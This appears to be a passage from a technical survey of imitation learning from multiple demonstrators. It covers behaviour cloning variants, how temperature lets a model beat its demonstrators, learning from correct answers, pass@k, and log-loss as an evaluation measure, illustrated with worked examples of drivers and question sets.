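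Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, state the assumption outright: all the demonstrations are trying to convey a single, consistent policy. They treat every action within a distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one as something the person may have meant. For each recorded action, with $C$ the set of actions within that distance, the loss is

$$-\sum_{a' \in C} \hat{\pi}(a' \mid s)\, \log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

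where $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy restricted to $C$ and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks one action inside $C$, whether or not it is the recorded one. The policy can therefore shift each demonstration a little until a simple rule fits them all. If $\Delta$ is zero, this is again behaviour cloning.

Twenty people each spent two minutes teaching a robot arm to play air hockey with a joystick. Across 50 tests per method, with training sets of 200 to 3,200 recorded steps, the arm hit the puck significantly more often with this method than with behaviour cloning or two alternatives. One alternative was Beliaev and colleagues' method, which was designed to use a record of who demonstrated what. It was tested without that record, so its poor result is weak evidence of how well it works. In simulations, too large a $\Delta$ made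 the policy cruder than what people intended, and Sagheb and Losey warn that it may then do worse than behaviour cloning. To set $\Delta$, the designer has to guess in advance how far people's actions stray from their intentions.

Pan and colleagues infer skill by training a classifier to guess who made each recorded move. If skilled people make good moves more often, a move's likely author is a clue to its quality. The method alternates between scoring moves and re-estimating people's expertise. The labels can come out exactly reversed, with good moves labelled bad, so an expert has to check a few of them. They used five checks in their main experiments, and a single one worked about as well.

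In a simulation of a four-legged robot where only about a tenth of the data was good, this method earned a reward of 5,932, compared with 1,473 for behaviour cloning. An established method trained only on the good data earned 5,542, but did better than this method in the three other simulations. All six demonstrators were mixtures of two saved versions of the same program, one from early in its training and one from the end, so the data was guaranteed to meet the assumption of one good policy.

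### When demonstrators differ in preference

Ana and Dora show what happens to these methods when the assumption is false. Suppose the possible actions are left, straight on and right, and the two supply equal amounts of data, with Ana always going left and Dora always going right.

Beliaev and colleagues' model can explain this in two ways. In the first, the optimal policy goes left or right with equal probability and both women are fully skilled. Each recorded action then has a probability of 1/2, so the log-loss is 1 bit. In the second, the optimal policy always goes left, Ana is fully skilled and Dora steers at random. Ana's actions then have a probability of 1 and Dora's a probability of 1/3, so the average log-loss is (0 + 1.58)/2 = 0.79 bits. The second explanation fits better, although Dora has never steered at random. An explanation with Dora as the expert and Ana steering at random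 fits equally well.

With five steering angles instead of three, a driver who steered at random would turn right only a fifth of the time. The explanation that calls one of the drivers unskilled now has a log-loss of 1.16 bits, and the explanation that calls both skilled fits better. Whether Dora counts as a good driver therefore depends on how finely someone divided the steering angles.

Sagheb and Losey's method can do worse. If $\Delta$ is 40 degrees, driving straight ahead is within $\Delta$ of both Ana's turn of 30 degrees left and Dora's turn of 30 degrees right. A policy that always drives at the post then has the lowest possible loss, because it is confident and close enough to every demonstrator. If $\Delta$ is tiny, the method is ordinary cloning, and the single-peaked policies that Sagheb and Losey trained would also aim at the post. In Pan and colleagues' method, the expert who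 checks the labels would have to choose one of the two turns as the good one, even though neither is better.

A weaker assumption copes better with this case. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that people share a reward and that someone can declare how far short of the optimum each person may fall. They keep every reward function $r$ that is compatible with all of these declarations:

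$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_j \Big\{\, r : \max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_j) \le \varepsilon_j \Big\}$$

Here $V_r$ is the return under reward $r$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is the declared shortfall of person $j$. If an engineer declares both Ana and Dora optimal, a reward for any untouched crossing stays in the set, so the method can accept both of their strategies without treating either as a mistake. A reward for passing on the left drops out, because Dora would be far from optimal under it.

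This method cannot reconcile people who want different things. If da Silva's parents both count as nearly optimal, it rules out any reward that captures one parent's priorities but makes the other's driving look bad. It never rules out a reward that is the same for everything, since nobody can fall short under it, but such a reward gives a policy no guidance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and take extra steps to avoid choosing such rewards. Someone also has to supply the shortfalls, which requires judging who drives well.

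Most of the tests described here could not have exposed this weakness. Hitting a puck and placing a nut on a rod have a clear measure of success, so a method can override some people's habits without scoring worse. When demonstrators disagree about the goal, a high return shows only that the policy serves the goal the evaluator wrote into the reward.

### Beating every demonstrator without knowing who is good

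A model can sometimes beat all of its demonstrators without estimating anyone's skill. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, meaning that the model's average reward is higher than the best demonstrator's. A model that exactly copies the mix of demonstrators can't achieve this, because averaging their policies also averages their rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case in which each demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question.

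Lowering the sampling temperature $\tau$ changes the policy after training. The usual formula raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$, the policy is unchanged. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the policy always takes the action most common in the data, as if the demonstrators had voted. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit. They prove that the model beats the best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always taking the most probable action beats that demonstrator.

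Suppose three people answer questions with two possible answers. Each person is right on 60% of the questions, independently of the others, and always gives the same answer to the same question. All three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right on 64.8%.

| People who are right | Share of questions | Copy is right at τ = 1 | Copy is right at τ = 0.5 | Copy is right near τ = 0 |
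|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 21.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 43.2% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| One | 28.8% | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| None | 6.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All questions** | 100% | **60%** | **61.9%** | **64.8%** |

With 101 such people, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. This gain depends on people making their errors independently. If the three people learned from the same faulty textbook and always agree, the copy is right 60% of the time at every temperature. If they always agree on half of the questions and are independent on the rest, the majority is right 62.4% of the time. On trick questions that each person gets right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%, so a low temperature makes the copy worse than the people it learned from.

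The result is very different if people know the answers but sometimes slip. Suppose each person answers wrongly 40% of the time, with each error random and independent, even on a repeated question. With enough data, 60% of the recorded answers to every question are right, so the most probable answer is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a single demonstrator is enough when the errors are random. A low temperature can remove random slips completely, but it can remove a mistaken belief only if other people outvote it.

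### Chess under a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training neural networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of chess games. The games came from lichess, a free chess site whose archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion games. Players on the site have ratings that estimate their strength from their results. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and outcome of each game, but not the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

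Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The network had five attempts at each move and lost the game if none was legal. To put the results on the players' rating scale, the researchers first had Stockfish play against programs with known human-like strength, and this gave its three levels ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. They repeated the procedure at sampling temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

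At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Each clearly surpassed the strongest player in its training data, but only at low temperatures. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games played by the network capped at 1000 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%. The network also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The chance of winning rose unevenly, by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly and then blunder at a critical moment. The vote removes these blunders if different players make different ones.

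Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network capped at 1500 failed because its data was less diverse. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the players' moves did vary less as the cap rose. But most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so this measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, and it compares only three datasets. The failure could also come from a limit on what such a small network can learn without seeing the board, since the two successful networks also stopped at around 1500. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

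Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, so temperature matters outside chess too. But the test can't show transcendence, because it did not compare the models with any of the people whose writing they learned from.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outperform the best demonstrator. One is voting, which they call skill denoising. The other two are skill selection, where different people know about different things, and skill generalisation, where the model combines knowledge that no single person has.

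The experiments tested all three using simulated people who wrote paragraphs about a fictional world. For denoising, each simulated person believed a mixture of true facts and independently chosen falsehoods. With 100 people who each knew only 20% of the facts, a language model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. Choosing the most probable answer works like a vote, which can be right even when most people are wrong, because the false answers are scattered over many alternatives while the true ones coincide. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single person.

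Skill selection can work at a temperature of 1, because it depends on who supplied which data. For two people $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact copy can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_a(x) - r_b(x)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the reward $a$ would earn on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a recorded answer to $x$ came from $a$. In other words, people must mostly demonstrate what they are good at. Suppose the chemist and the historian, who each score 90% in their own field and 50% in the other, now supply three quarters of the answers in their own field instead of all of them. The copy is then right 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of the time, which still beats the 70% that either person scores on a mixed test.

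The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one of the two people is better on every question and supplies most of the answers, the expression is positive, but the copy still does worse than that person because it sometimes answers like the other.

In the experiments on selection, a model trained on the writing of simulated people who knew as little as 1% of the facts could be nearly perfect, provided there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Selection is meant to cope with shared misconceptions, which voting cannot correct. But as Abreu and colleagues describe the experiment, each simulated person's errors were random and independent, so it does not show how well selection copes with shared errors.

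Skill generalisation, which requires combining what different people know, was harder. For example, one person might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, but nobody knows both. On questions like this, the model was right 34% of the time, against 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts. Varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's accuracy to 37%, and writing out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the task into one of selection, because somebody in the data knows the answer to each step.

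### One model at four temperatures

The five drivers show how much a reported return depends on the temperature. At the point where a careful driver turns, 40% of the recorded actions go left, 40% go right and 20%, all Emil's, go straight on. Suppose a copy that goes straight on there hits the post 40% of the time, as Emil does, and that temperature affects nothing else.

| Sampling temperature | Runs that turn late | Return | Against the average (0.92) | Against the best (1) |
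|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 0.90 | Worse | Worse |
| 1 | 20% | 0.92 | Equal | Worse |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.96 | Better | Worse |
| Near 0 | 0% | 1.00 | Better | Equal |

These results all come from the same trained model. At a temperature of 0.5, it outperforms the average driver but not Ana. At a temperature of 2, it outperforms neither. A reported return therefore means little unless the paper also names the benchmark and the sampling temperature. A comparison between two models is fair only if both had the same chance to use a favourable setting.

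The temperature with the highest return can also represent the demonstrators least accurately. At a temperature near 0, one extra left turn in the data is enough to make the model turn left in every run, even though half of the careful drivers go right.

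## Judging correctness instead of resemblance

A policy that always passes the post on the left represents the five drivers badly, but all its runs succeed, and for many uses only success matters. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write about 8,500 grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. The writers had to explain their steps but could use their own styles. The test checked only a model's final number, so a model could phrase its solutions as no writer would and still get full marks.

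The written steps were still useful for training. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning (further training) on full solutions, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to give only the final number.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* turns this situation into a formal problem. A question $x$ comes from some source $\mathcal{D}$, and a whole written answer $y$ counts as a single action. In the simplest case the reward $r_*(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so each question has a correct-answer set

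$$\sigma_*(x) = \{\, y : r_*(x,y) = 1 \,\}$$

"Correct" here means complete and worth full credit, so a true remark that leaves the question half answered does not count. The set can be enormous, because a change of wording or punctuation makes a different answer. The value $V(\pi)$ of a policy is the share of questions it answers correctly, and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ has to come close to the value of the demonstrator $\tilde\pi$:

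$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\tilde\pi) - \varepsilon$$

With several authors, $\tilde\pi$ is their mixture policy and $V(\tilde\pi)$ is their average success rate. Suppose six authors are always right, four are right 75% of the time, and all ten write equally many solutions. Their average is 90%, so with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the model must get at least 88% of new questions right, but it can write its solutions in any style.

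A model can easily match the authors' score in some cases where it can't match their distribution of answers. Suppose there are 20 questions, each with two possible answers, both correct. Any policy scores 100% without training. Now suppose an author tossed a coin once for each question to decide which answer to use, and the model sees ten of this author's answers. At least ten questions remain unseen, and nothing in the data predicts the author's choices on those.

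### Simple authors or a simple answer key

No method can generalise to new questions without assuming something about what it is learning. One option is to assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited set $\Pi$. The other is to assume that the reward function belongs to a known, limited set $\mathcal{R}$ and place no limits on how demonstrators write. The relevant measure of each set is the logarithm of its size, which is roughly the number of parameters needed to pick out one member. A model with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32N}$ functions, so the base-2 logarithm of the set's size is at most $32N$.

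A reward function that outputs only 0 or 1 works like an answer key. If ten questions have three correct answers each, there is one true key, but authors who are always right can differ in which correct answers they give. Even if we count only authors who choose evenly among some non-empty subset of the three, there are 7 possibilities per question and $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, possible policies. The set $\Pi$ would have to contain the policy that describes the authors. With many authors, this means modelling everyone's methods and phrasing.

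Conversely, any policy in $\Pi$ can easily be turned into a key that accepts exactly the answers its author might give. If the author is always right, everything on that key is correct, so a model that satisfies it also satisfies the true key. A limited set of possible authors therefore yields a set of keys that is no larger, and a method that can learn when there are few possible keys can also learn when there are few possible authors. So the assumption about keys is weaker when the demonstrations are optimal. The argument fails for authors who make mistakes, because their keys would accept the mistakes too.

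### What likelihood guarantees

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the assumption about demonstrators. They study behaviour cloning with log-loss, which is the same as choosing the policy that gives the data the highest likelihood. If the expert's policy is in $\Pi$ and the data contains $n$ runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

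Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy's distribution of runs and the expert's. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. Two policies with nearly the same distribution of runs earn nearly the same return, whatever the reward is.

If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the gap in return shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs, so doubling the runs halves the gap. If the expert acts randomly, the gap may shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it would then take four times as many runs.

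The slow term in the bound depends on how much the expert's actions differ in value, and it is zero when all the actions taken are equally good. A pool of people therefore doesn't necessarily lead to the slow rate, even though it looks like a random expert. Ana's and Dora's choice of sides adds nothing to the slow term, but Emil's late turns increase it.

This guarantee covers every reward, including ones nobody has thought of, and the learned policy also reproduces the demonstrators' proportions. But the guarantee applies in this form only if some policy in $\Pi$ describes the demonstrators exactly.

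### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

Suppose a question has eight possible answers, A to H, and we know only that one of two answer keys is true. The first accepts A, B, C and D, and the second accepts A, E, F, G and H. The second is in fact true, and every author writes A.

Maximum likelihood requires a policy for each key, and a natural choice is one that picks evenly among the answers the key accepts. The first policy gives A a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/5, so each demonstration favours the first by a factor of 1.25. After ten demonstrations the factor is about 9, and it keeps growing. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong key, and the resulting policy writes A, B, C or D with equal probability. It is right 25% of the time, even though every demonstration was correct. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* shows that with longer keys built in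 the same way, accuracy can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

More varied authors would have prevented this. A single demonstration of E has zero probability under the first policy, so it would rule that policy out.

The other failure arises when the set of policies is too large. Suppose there are 100 equally common questions, each with possible answers 0 and 1. Under the true answer key, only 0 is ever correct, and under an alternative key, both answers always are. The model is trained on ten demonstrations, all of them 0. If we allow every policy that is always right under at least one key, then a policy that answers 0 on the demonstrated questions and 1 on all the others has the highest possible likelihood, but it is right on at most 10 of the 100 questions. A policy that answers 0 everywhere is always right but has the same likelihood, so likelihood gives no reason to prefer it.

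The two examples show that maximum likelihood can fail even when the true key is known to be on a short list. They don't show that ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong in this way. A flexible network would learn to write A in the first example and would probably answer 0 everywhere in the second.

### Weighing the answer keys

The paper's own method keeps a weight for every candidate key and goes through the demonstrations one at a time. For authors who are always right, it works as follows.

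1. Give every key a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer whose accepting keys have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the author's answer and set the weight of every key that rejects it to 0.
4. Double the weight of every key that accepts the author's answer but rejects the learner's. Leave the keys that accept both unchanged.

In both examples above, this method is right from the start, because A and 0 are the answers that both keys accept.

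The doubling makes the method efficient. Suppose there are eight keys, one of them true. On each question, every remaining key except the true one accepts answer X, and every remaining key except one false key accepts answer Y. The author always writes Y, which eliminates the false key that rejects it. A simple majority vote among the remaining keys ties on every question, so if ties go to X, the vote is wrong seven times in a row. With doubling, the true key has a weight of 2 after the first mistake. On the second question, X has a total weight of 6 and Y has 7, so the learner writes Y, and it stays right from then on.

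A short argument limits the number of mistakes in general. The learner's answer has the most weight behind it, so the keys that accept only this answer weigh at least as much together as the keys that accept only the author's. The first group drops to zero and the second doubles, so the total weight never rises above its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true key is never eliminated, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes,

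$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$$

The learner never finds out which of its answers were mistakes. With a million candidate keys, it still makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many correct answers each question has.

To get a policy for new questions, the method saves its state at every step of a single pass through the data. For each new question, it picks a saved state at random and gives the answer that state would give. If the demonstrators sometimes make mistakes, smaller weight changes keep one bad demonstration from eliminating the true key.

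For a fixed level of confidence, the number of demonstrations needed grows as $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon$ when the demonstrators are always right and as $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Cutting the permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 10 times as much data in the first case and 100 times as much in the second. Maximum likelihood has the same two rates under the other assumption, with $|\Pi|$ in place of $|\mathcal{R}|$.

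So far this result is theoretical, and nobody can train a large model this way. A direct implementation stores a weight for every key, which for a network with $N$ parameters could mean $2^{32N}$ weights. The paper also leaves open which set of reward functions to use for a language model.

### Several attempts at each question

Many tests let a model answer a question several times and count the question as solved if any attempt is right. With $k$ attempts, the score is called pass@k. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each attempt and its attempts are independent, it solves the question with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

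Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition maths problems, without worked steps, and tested it on 500 others after each pass through the data.

| Passes through the data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
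| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% |

The most heavily trained version is the best with one attempt and the worst with 256. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training concentrated the model's probability on a single answer that was often wrong, so further attempts mostly repeated it. They illustrate the trade-off with two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so it scores 50% with any number of attempts. Another has a 10% chance of solving each problem per attempt, and it overtakes the first model at seven attempts. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2021. As training continued, their model's score with one attempt kept improving even after its log-loss on test problems began to worsen, while its score with 100 attempts fell sharply.

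In September 2026, *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* compared a model that has several attempts with the people it learned from. Its measure is the demonstrator's value minus the model's pass@k value:

$$V(\tilde\pi) - V^{k}(\hat\pi)$$

Crediting the model with the best of its $k$ answers is lenient, because the demonstrator gives only one. A model that is right 20% of the time on every question scores 67% with five independent attempts, so it would match a demonstrator who is right on 67% of questions at the first try. Someone who reads only one of the model's answers to each question would find it far worse than the demonstrator.

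A second attempt can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrators choose the right one 52% of the time. A model with one attempt must identify which answer is slightly more common, which takes thousands of demonstrations. Halving the margin roughly quadruples that number. A model with two attempts can give both answers, so it is certain to include the right one. The paper proves that allowing any $k \ge 2$ attempts reduces the worst-case requirement from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$, however poor the demonstrators are.

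Further attempts help less. Allowing $k$ attempts divides the part of the requirement that depends on the number of candidate keys by $\log k$, so going from 2 attempts to 16 divides that part by four. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* had already found a similar gain for authors who are always right. With a million keys, its learner fails on at most 19 questions with one attempt, 9 with three and 4 with fifteen.

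All these results depend on picking out the best attempt without error. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, but a trained grader may not. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to score solutions and returned the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400 and then declined, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the grader scores highly. The grader's training labels were also imperfect, because some solutions reached the right number by flawed reasoning.

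### The variety that correctness scores ignore

Suppose 95 of 100 authors solve a problem with algebra and five with a drawing. A model that always uses algebra can get full marks for correctness, but a pupil who would have understood only the drawing never sees one. A dialect, a style of proof or a minority school of thought can disappear in the same way.

Theoretical work suggests that a learner can produce correct output without producing varied output. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) studies a learner that sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid strings. Its algorithm does this by repeatedly narrowing the range of what it produces. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines whether a learner can avoid invalid output and still have breadth. It defines breadth strictly, as the ability to produce every valid string that was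 not in the training data.

In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) use a measure that can detect neglected topics and styles. They treat strings as points in a space and measure the share of valid strings that a generator produces in each sufficiently large region, so good coverage elsewhere cannot make up for a neglected region. In one dimension, a single generator can achieve the best possible coverage for every candidate language at once. In two or more dimensions, better coverage for one candidate can require worse coverage for another, so the designer has to decide which to favour. These results concern idealised learners with unlimited computing power and don't measure how much variety a particular fine-tuned model has lost.

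Variety in a model's answers matters only for some uses. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* gives the example of a mathematics olympiad, where any complete solution earns full marks regardless of whose style it resembles. But variety does matter for a textbook meant to teach several methods, or for a simulation of pupils, which should reproduce their wrong answers too. For uses like these, an evaluator has to measure variety separately from correctness.

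Even an evaluator who cares only about correctness has some reason to value variety. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model that concentrated on its most likely answers solved fewer problems than one with more varied answers when both had many attempts.

### When people disagree about what is correct

People rarely dispute the answers to grade-school arithmetic problems, while some other questions have no agreed answer. After checking whether people agreed on the answers to their arithmetic problems, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors.

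Suppose a dataset includes the question of whether 0 is a natural number, which is a matter of convention, and 80% of the authors answer yes and 20% no. If the answer key accepts only yes, the authors as a whole score 80% and a model that always says yes scores 100%. If the key accepts only no, the authors score 20% and the model scores 0%. Whether the model beats the authors therefore depends on which group wrote the key.

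One response is to require the model to do at least as well as the authors under every plausible key. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* calls this robust evaluation. In this example, a model that answers yes or no must say yes at least 80% of the time to meet the requirement under the first key and no at least 20% of the time to meet it under the second. It can do both only by copying the authors' proportions exactly, so value matching becomes distribution matching again. With two attempts, the model can give both answers and score 100% under either key. The paper proves that the faster $1/\varepsilon$ rate still holds under robust evaluation, although the further gain from larger $k$ can disappear when the permitted shortfall is small.

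*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* suggests another solution. Where there is no clear consensus, a model should give a fuller answer that conveys the uncertainty rather than try to reproduce the proportions in its training data. Here it could explain that both conventions are in use, and both groups might accept that. This works for many questions put to a language model, if the markers give credit for such an answer. It doesn't help da Silva's robot, which has to choose one style of driving when it takes the children to school.

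Disagreement also makes it harder to learn what counts as correct. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study cases where no candidate answer key is exactly right, for example because markers apply different standards. They count the learner's mistakes and subtract the number of questions on which the best candidate key is wrong about which answers are acceptable. If the learner sees only one acceptable answer per question, this excess can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with just three candidate keys. If the learner is also told whether its own answer was acceptable, one method has an excess that grows much more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of questions. For the same three keys, showing the learner every acceptable answer keeps the excess below a fixed limit.

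Pour and colleagues also warn against marking a model with whichever answer key accepts the most demonstrated answers, a benchmark they attribute to *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Such a key may also accept many wrong answers. In the extreme case, a key that accepts everything fits any set of demonstrations perfectly and marks every answer a model gives as correct. Correct demonstrations don't show which answers to reject, so the evaluator needs another source of judgements about wrong answers.

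## Measuring how likely the model finds held-out human behaviour

A correctness score does not show whether simulated traffic moves as real traffic does, or whether simulated pupils make pupils' mistakes in the right proportions. To find out, an evaluator can check how much probability the model gives to held-out human actions. For $n$ such actions $a_i$, each taken in a situation $s_i$, the log-loss of a model $q$ is

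$$L(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This section uses likelihood, which the previous section treated as a training goal, to test finished models. If a model assigns a probability of 1/2 to every recorded action, its log-loss is 1 bit.

### Why a perfect model does not reach zero

At the point where a careful driver turns, 40% of the five drivers' recorded actions go left, 40% go right and 20% go straight on. A model that sees only the situation does best by matching these frequencies, and its log-loss is then 0.8 × log₂(1/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 1.52 bits. In general, the expected log-loss has two parts:

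$$\mathbb{E}[L(q)] = H(A \mid S) + \mathbb{E}_S\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{mix}}(\cdot \mid S)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid S)\big)\Big]$$

The first part, the conditional entropy $H(A \mid S)$, is the average unpredictability of the action $A$ for someone who knows the situation $S$. It comes from the demonstrators' behaviour, and no model with the same inputs can have a lower expected log-loss. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the mixture policy, and is zero only when they are equal. A model that gives each of the three actions a probability of 1/3 has a log-loss of 1.58 bits, but only 0.06 bits come from its own errors.

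The temperature settings from the earlier comparison of returns show how far this standard can depart from return. The same trained copy has these scores at the turning point:

| Sampling temperature | Return | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.54 bits |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.57 bits |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |

The setting with the best return has the worst log-loss, because it gives almost no probability to Emil's late turns. If the model gives even one held-out action a probability of zero, the average log-loss is infinite.

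### Variation within people and between them

Part of the floor comes from people differing from one another, and part from individuals who do not always do the same thing. If $Z$ stands for the demonstrator, the floor splits exactly:

$$H(A \mid S) = H(A \mid S, Z) + I(A; Z \mid S)$$

The first term is the unpredictability that remains when the model knows who is acting. The second, the mutual information between action and demonstrator, is the reduction that this knowledge brings. Here are three versions of Ana and Dora, who supply equal amounts of data:

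| How they drive | Floor without identity | Floor with identity | Part that lies between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always goes left, Dora always right | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each keeps to her own side in 90% of runs | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Each tosses a coin every time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The pooled data is the same in all three cases, with half of the turns going each way. An evaluator who has discarded the names cannot tell from single turns whether the two women have opposite habits or none.

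A model with memory can recover some of the information that the names would have provided. The copy that remembered its first turn did this on the course with ten posts.

Splitting unpredictability into differences between people and variation within one person does not separate skill from strategy. At the turning point of the five-driver course, all 1.52 bits come from differences between people, because each driver always does the same thing there. Those differences include both the harmless choice of side and Emil's lateness. Only Emil ever gets closer to the post, and he picks a side there on impulse, so up to 1 bit of unpredictability comes from variation within one person.

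The within-person part is not always random either. Suppose Ana passes on the right whenever the sun is in her eyes, but the recordings leave out the sun. Her choices look inconsistent until someone adds the sun's position to the model's inputs, which lowers the floor.

### Which losses can be compared

Suppose two models predict the turns of Ana and Dora in the first version above. One receives the driver's name and has a log-loss of 0.30 bits, while the other doesn't and has a log-loss of 1.05 bits. The first predicts better, but its loss is 0.30 bits above its floor, and the second's is only 0.05 bits above its own. The comparison shows that names are useful, but not that the first model learned more from the information it had.

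To compare how well two models have learned, an evaluator should give them the same information, including any history, and test them on the same held-out actions. Both losses then have the same floor, which cancels when the evaluator subtracts one loss from the other, so the evaluator does not need to know its value.

The models being compared must also represent actions in the same way. Halving the width of a model's steering bins raises its log-loss by 1 bit if people use both halves of each original bin equally, even though the model's driving hasn't changed. For continuous actions, the model outputs a probability density, so the log-loss also depends on the unit. Measuring angles in radians instead of degrees lowers it by 5.8 bits and can make it negative.

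A single log-loss is hard to interpret because the floor, the lowest achievable loss, is usually unknown. When a situation recurs many times, the evaluator can estimate the floor by counting what people did. But most driving situations and most sentences occur only once. In those cases, a model's loss on a large enough fresh sample gives only an upper bound on the floor, and a better model may later lower that bound.

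Log-loss also counts every step equally. In a run of 100 steps, a model may predict 99 routine steps perfectly but give the right action a probability of only 1/2 at the one step where a mistake causes a crash. That one step adds just 0.01 bits to the average loss per step.

### One recorded future per scene

Researchers who predict traffic often measure distance instead of likelihood. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and recorded positions of a road user. But the recording shows only one of the things the driver might have done.

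Suppose a car approaches a barrier, and drivers are equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or right of the centre line after passing it. The table compares only final positions. "Best of 32" is the distance between the recorded position and the nearest of 32 sampled positions, averaged over many recordings.

| Policy | Average error | Best of 32 | Log-loss of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
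| Always straight at the barrier | 10 m | 10 m | Infinite |
| Always left | 10 m | 10 m | Infinite |
| Left or right, equally often | 10 m | About 0 m | 1 bit |
| Straight in 80% of runs, left in 10%, right in 10% | 10 m | 0.3 m | 3.3 bits |

All four policies have the same average error. The faithful policy picks the wrong side half the time and is then 20 metres off, while the policy that always crashes is always 10 metres off. Squared error would again rank the crashing policy first. Scoring only the best of 32 futures removes the penalty for variety, but the last policy then scores well even though it hits the barrier in four runs out of five.

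Log-loss works with one recording per scene because an evaluator averages it over many scenes. The faithful policy gave a probability of 1/2 to whichever way each driver went, and no other policy has a lower expected loss over the whole test.

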